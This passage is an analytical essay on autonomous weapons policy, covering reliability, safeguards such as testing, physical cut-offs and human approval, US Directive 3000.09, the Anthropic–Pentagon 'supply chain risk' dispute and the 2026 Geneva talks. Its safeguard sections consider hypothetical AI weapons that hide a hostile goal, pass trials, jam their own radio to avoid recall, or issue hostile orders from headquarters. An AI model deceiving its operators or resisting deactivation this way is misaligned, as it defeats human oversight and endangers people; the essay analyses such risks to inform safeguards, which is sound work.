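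The idea works best for errors of recognition, since a weapon with better sensors and software should rarely mistake a toy for a gun. But the total number of mistakes could still rise if armies use the better weapons more. If a weapon makes a mistake once in 100 attacks, an army that makes 1,000 attacks with it will get ten wrong. If a better model makes a mistake only once in 1,000 attacks, but the army trusts it enough to make 100,000, then 100 will go wrong.

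Other faults of today's weapons carry over to more capable ones and may get worse. Better software doesn't fix a badly chosen score, and a more capable system is better at finding ways to exploit it. People are also likely to trust machines even more than they should, because supervisors have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Jamming will still cut weapons off from their commanders, and a more capable weapon can do more while it is out of contact.

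Some features of the long-term danger have no counterpart in today's accidents. No fielded weapon is known to have hidden a goal or resisted recall in order to pursue one. The Patriot shootdowns are good evidence that crews trust machines too much, but they are almost no help in judging whether a future weapon would deceive its crew. Evidence on that question has to come from experiments on more capable AI.

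The idea of a single line also treats competence as one quality, but Scharre expects AI to be much smarter than people in some ways and dumber in others. A command system might plan a campaign brilliantly and still misread a ceasefire message, so an army could face both kinds of danger at once. A competent weapon can also be dangerous without any hostile goal, as in *Slaughterbots*, where murderers use drones that work perfectly.

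Making weapons more reliable would therefore reduce battlefield errors without removing the danger of hostile goals, and could indirectly increase that danger. An army whose drones almost never hit the wrong target would have good reason to buy more of them and supervise them less, leaving fewer people to notice if the software had learned a bad goal.

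## What rules and technical limits would prevent

Engineers designed most safeguards for autonomous weapons to handle breakdowns and mistakes. A limit that handles an ordinary malfunction well can still do little about the long-term danger, because a capable weapon with a hostile goal, unlike a broken machine, might work against it.

| Safeguard | Ordinary malfunction | Capable weapon with a hostile goal |
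|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Catches common faults, if the trials resemble the war | Weak, because good behaviour in trials doesn't reveal the goal behind it |
| Frozen software | Stops new faults from developing in the field | Preserves whatever goal the training produced |
| Limits on time and area | Contain the damage | Help if the limit is physical |
| Physical cut-offs | Stop the weapon, if someone notices the fault in time | Strong for a single weapon, weaker if the command software is hostile |
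| Human approval | Works if the reviewer has time and independent information | Weak if the reviewer relies on the system under review |
| No general-purpose AI in weapons | Removes one source of unpredictable errors | Removes the likeliest kind of hostile weapon, but not a hostile AI at a headquarters |

### Testing and frozen software

Testing is best at finding faults that occur often, but a weapon with a hostile goal might never fail a trial. For example, a drone that interferes with its own radio only when it expects a recall could pass years of routine exercises.

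More trials of the same kind would not expose such a drone. Testers would have to stage a convincing crisis or look inside the software for signs of the goal, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. Neither method is yet reliable enough to certify a weapon.

Freezing a weapon's software after its trials keeps the fielded version the same as the tested one. A frozen drone can't learn new errors from enemy decoys, but it keeps its old errors until the next update. If training has already produced a hostile goal, freezing preserves that goal in every copy. An army using a general-purpose model would also have to restrict the notes the model carries from one mission to the next.

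### What US policy requires

American policy relies heavily on testing and review. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from its operator. Operators need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off, and people must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon separately. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

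These are sensible rules for malfunctions. They also help a little against hostile goals, because they require a way to deactivate the weapon, but no provision deals specifically with software that tries to avoid deactivation. The waiver weakens the rules in both cases, since an army would be most tempted to field a weapon it did not understand during a military emergency.

The published requirements did not change in 2026, because the revision that President Trump ordered in June does not appear to have come out yet.

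### Time limits, cut-offs and approval

A limit on how long and where a weapon can operate works even if no one knows what has gone wrong. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can get about 33 kilometres from its launch point in 20 minutes, so it can reach anywhere in an area of roughly 3,500 square kilometres. Halving the flight time reduces that area by three-quarters.

Limits on armed drones should be physical, such as a small battery, because hostile software can't be relied on to enforce its own limits. An army would also need to limit how many drones could take off without people preparing them. Otherwise, hostile command software that could launch 1,000 fresh drones every 20 minutes could keep attacking until the supply ran out, even if each drone could fly only briefly.

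A physical cut-off, such as a separate circuit that disconnects the trigger, doesn't depend on the main software. Armies could also store explosives apart from the drones, or require two people with separate codes to arm each batch, as some nuclear forces do. These measures would probably do more than any software rule to stop a single hostile weapon. They are less useful if the hostile software is at a headquarters, because the people with the codes may believe its orders are genuine. These measures also slow down an army under attack.

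How well human approval works depends on where the reviewers get their information. Suppose software proposes ten wrongful targets and a reviewer catches eight. An equally good second reviewer using different sources would catch most of the other two, leaving fewer than one on average. If both reviewers look at the same screen, the second may catch almost nothing the first missed. Independent sources help against both malfunctions and hostile goals, but they require more money and time.

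### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A rule keeping general-purpose AI out of weapons would exclude the systems most capable of planning and deception, but it would do little to prevent accidents like those known so far. The Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft, for instance, used no such AI. To protect against a hostile AI at a headquarters, the rule would have to cover command software too. Armed forces that already use AI to rank targets would then have to give up much more.

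The United States has had a long legal dispute over a narrower rule. According to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted that September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

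Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited reliability in defending the restriction on weapons. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action. The Justice Department said in a court filing that Anthropic's position left the military unsure how it could use Claude and risked disabling systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

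On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation that month. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Her court also found that the government had kept working closely with Anthropic after calling it a threat, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

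In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block functions the military considered necessary and authorised by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other parts of the government can still use it.

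Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. In the latest known step, on 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Neither ruling settles whether a model like Claude is safe enough for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's concern has some technical basis, because a model's supplier could build in limits that commanders can't inspect, and a refusal during a battle could get people killed. But Anthropic stated its two limits openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy another model.

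That choice of suppliers also limits Anthropic's rule, because one company can't keep general-purpose AI out of weapons if a competitor will provide it. A ban on fully autonomous use doesn't cover systems in which people approve each strike, as they were supposed to do when Claude helped rank targets in Iran. The rule is best understood as protection against an unreliable weapon, and it would do much less about a hostile AI that advised commanders.

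### The text adopted in September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but the convention has no rules specifically about them.

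On the night of 4–5 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible international instrument. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the law of war applies, calls for human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

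Before the adoption, In den Bosch said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", according to a United Nations transcript. The description therefore covers a learning weapon if it can identify, select and attack targets by itself, whatever its designers built it for.

However, the adopted text does not appear to limit a weapon's learning. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". States were still discussing a clause on mission parameters on the last day. Türkiye said for the record that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within limits that people had already authorised. After the text was adopted, France listed elements it considered missing, including legal reviews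 of modified systems and limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters.

Even the earlier clause would have covered only part of the long-term danger. It would have applied to a drone that gave itself a new mission in the field, but not to one that learned a hostile goal in a simulator and never changed it.

It is less clear whether the text covers weapons that cannot be switched off. The December draft recommended that people be able to deactivate a weapon in good time, or that the weapon be able to disable or destroy itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a similar clause at the September session. The clause may have survived, since France did not list it among the gaps and campaigners did not list it among the cuts they criticised, but neither list was necessarily complete. Even if it survived, the clause would have been only a recommendation, because the draft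 used "should". The draft also allowed weapons that nobody could recall, as long as they could disable or destroy themselves.

Russia, the United States and other states weakened the final version, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). They removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. Removing design and development matters most for hostile goals, which would often form during training, long before anyone used the weapon. In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that he feared "should" would weaken existing duties.

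### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

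Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. No other state supported the demand. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian.

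The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). It prefers to clarify how existing law applies and to let states share their practices voluntarily. In 2025, it argued that the law of war doesn't expressly require human control. Britain agreed but replied that armies need such control to obey the law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

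China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3, though in September it had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Reports differ on France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of a binding law. France's September statement may explain the confusion, since France was willing to negotiate an instrument but also to accept a weaker mandate.

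The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. In a working paper (ICRC, 2026), it proposes restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told Alabama Public Radio that letting an algorithm decide who dies is a moral problem that better technology can't fix. Her objection would apply even to a weapon that never malfunctioned and had no hostile goal.

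The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. Anews reported that an expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the states agreed to "develop" rather than "negotiate" an instrument because some delegations had objected to the second word. The Red Cross regretted the result, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

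### Would a ban work?

Opponents of a ban argue that armies would lose useful weapons. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and India warned against holding back legitimate research. Autonomy also helps drones withstand jamming. Supporters of a treaty reply that it could prohibit some weapons and only regulate others. The Red Cross's proposal, for example, would allow guns that shoot down missiles. But it would prohibit autonomous drones that hunt soldiers, which an army short of troops might badly want, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

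Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which an inspector can count, because the difference between a semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting that takes seconds to change. Governments also resist letting outsiders examine their software. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

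Treaties can work without inspections, but the more useful the banned weapon is, the less a government can rely on its rivals to comply. States have largely respected the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system, though such lasers had limited military value. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspection system either, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret programme.

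A treaty could instead set rules that inspectors can check by looking, such as a cap on how many armed drones a country keeps ready to launch or a requirement to store drones apart from their explosives. Such rules would also make it harder for an AI or a small group to take over a large force. The December draft mentioned limits on the duration, area and number of attacks in an operation, but not on the number of weapons a state could own.

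The third objection is that countries that obeyed a ban would be vulnerable to those that broke it. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance that a country's robotic force turns on it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but makes its weapons slower. If only one side adopts the safeguard, that side's chance of losing a war rises by 3 percentage points. A government that feared both outcomes equally would not adopt it alone, because the safeguard would add 3 points of risk and remove only 0.9. If both sides adopted it, neither would be at a disadvantage and each would be 0.9 points safer.

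This is the best argument for an agreement, but an agreement might still fail because either side could gain 2.1 points by secretly dropping the safeguard. If the safeguard's drawbacks amount to less than 0.9 points, each country has a selfish reason to adopt it even without a treaty. Governments have a weaker selfish reason to prevent errors that mainly kill another country's civilians, so those errors may need binding rules more.

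States that want a treaty could also leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks. A separate treaty would avoid a Russian veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out. It might still make the banned weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but it would do much less to stop a major power from building a large automated force.
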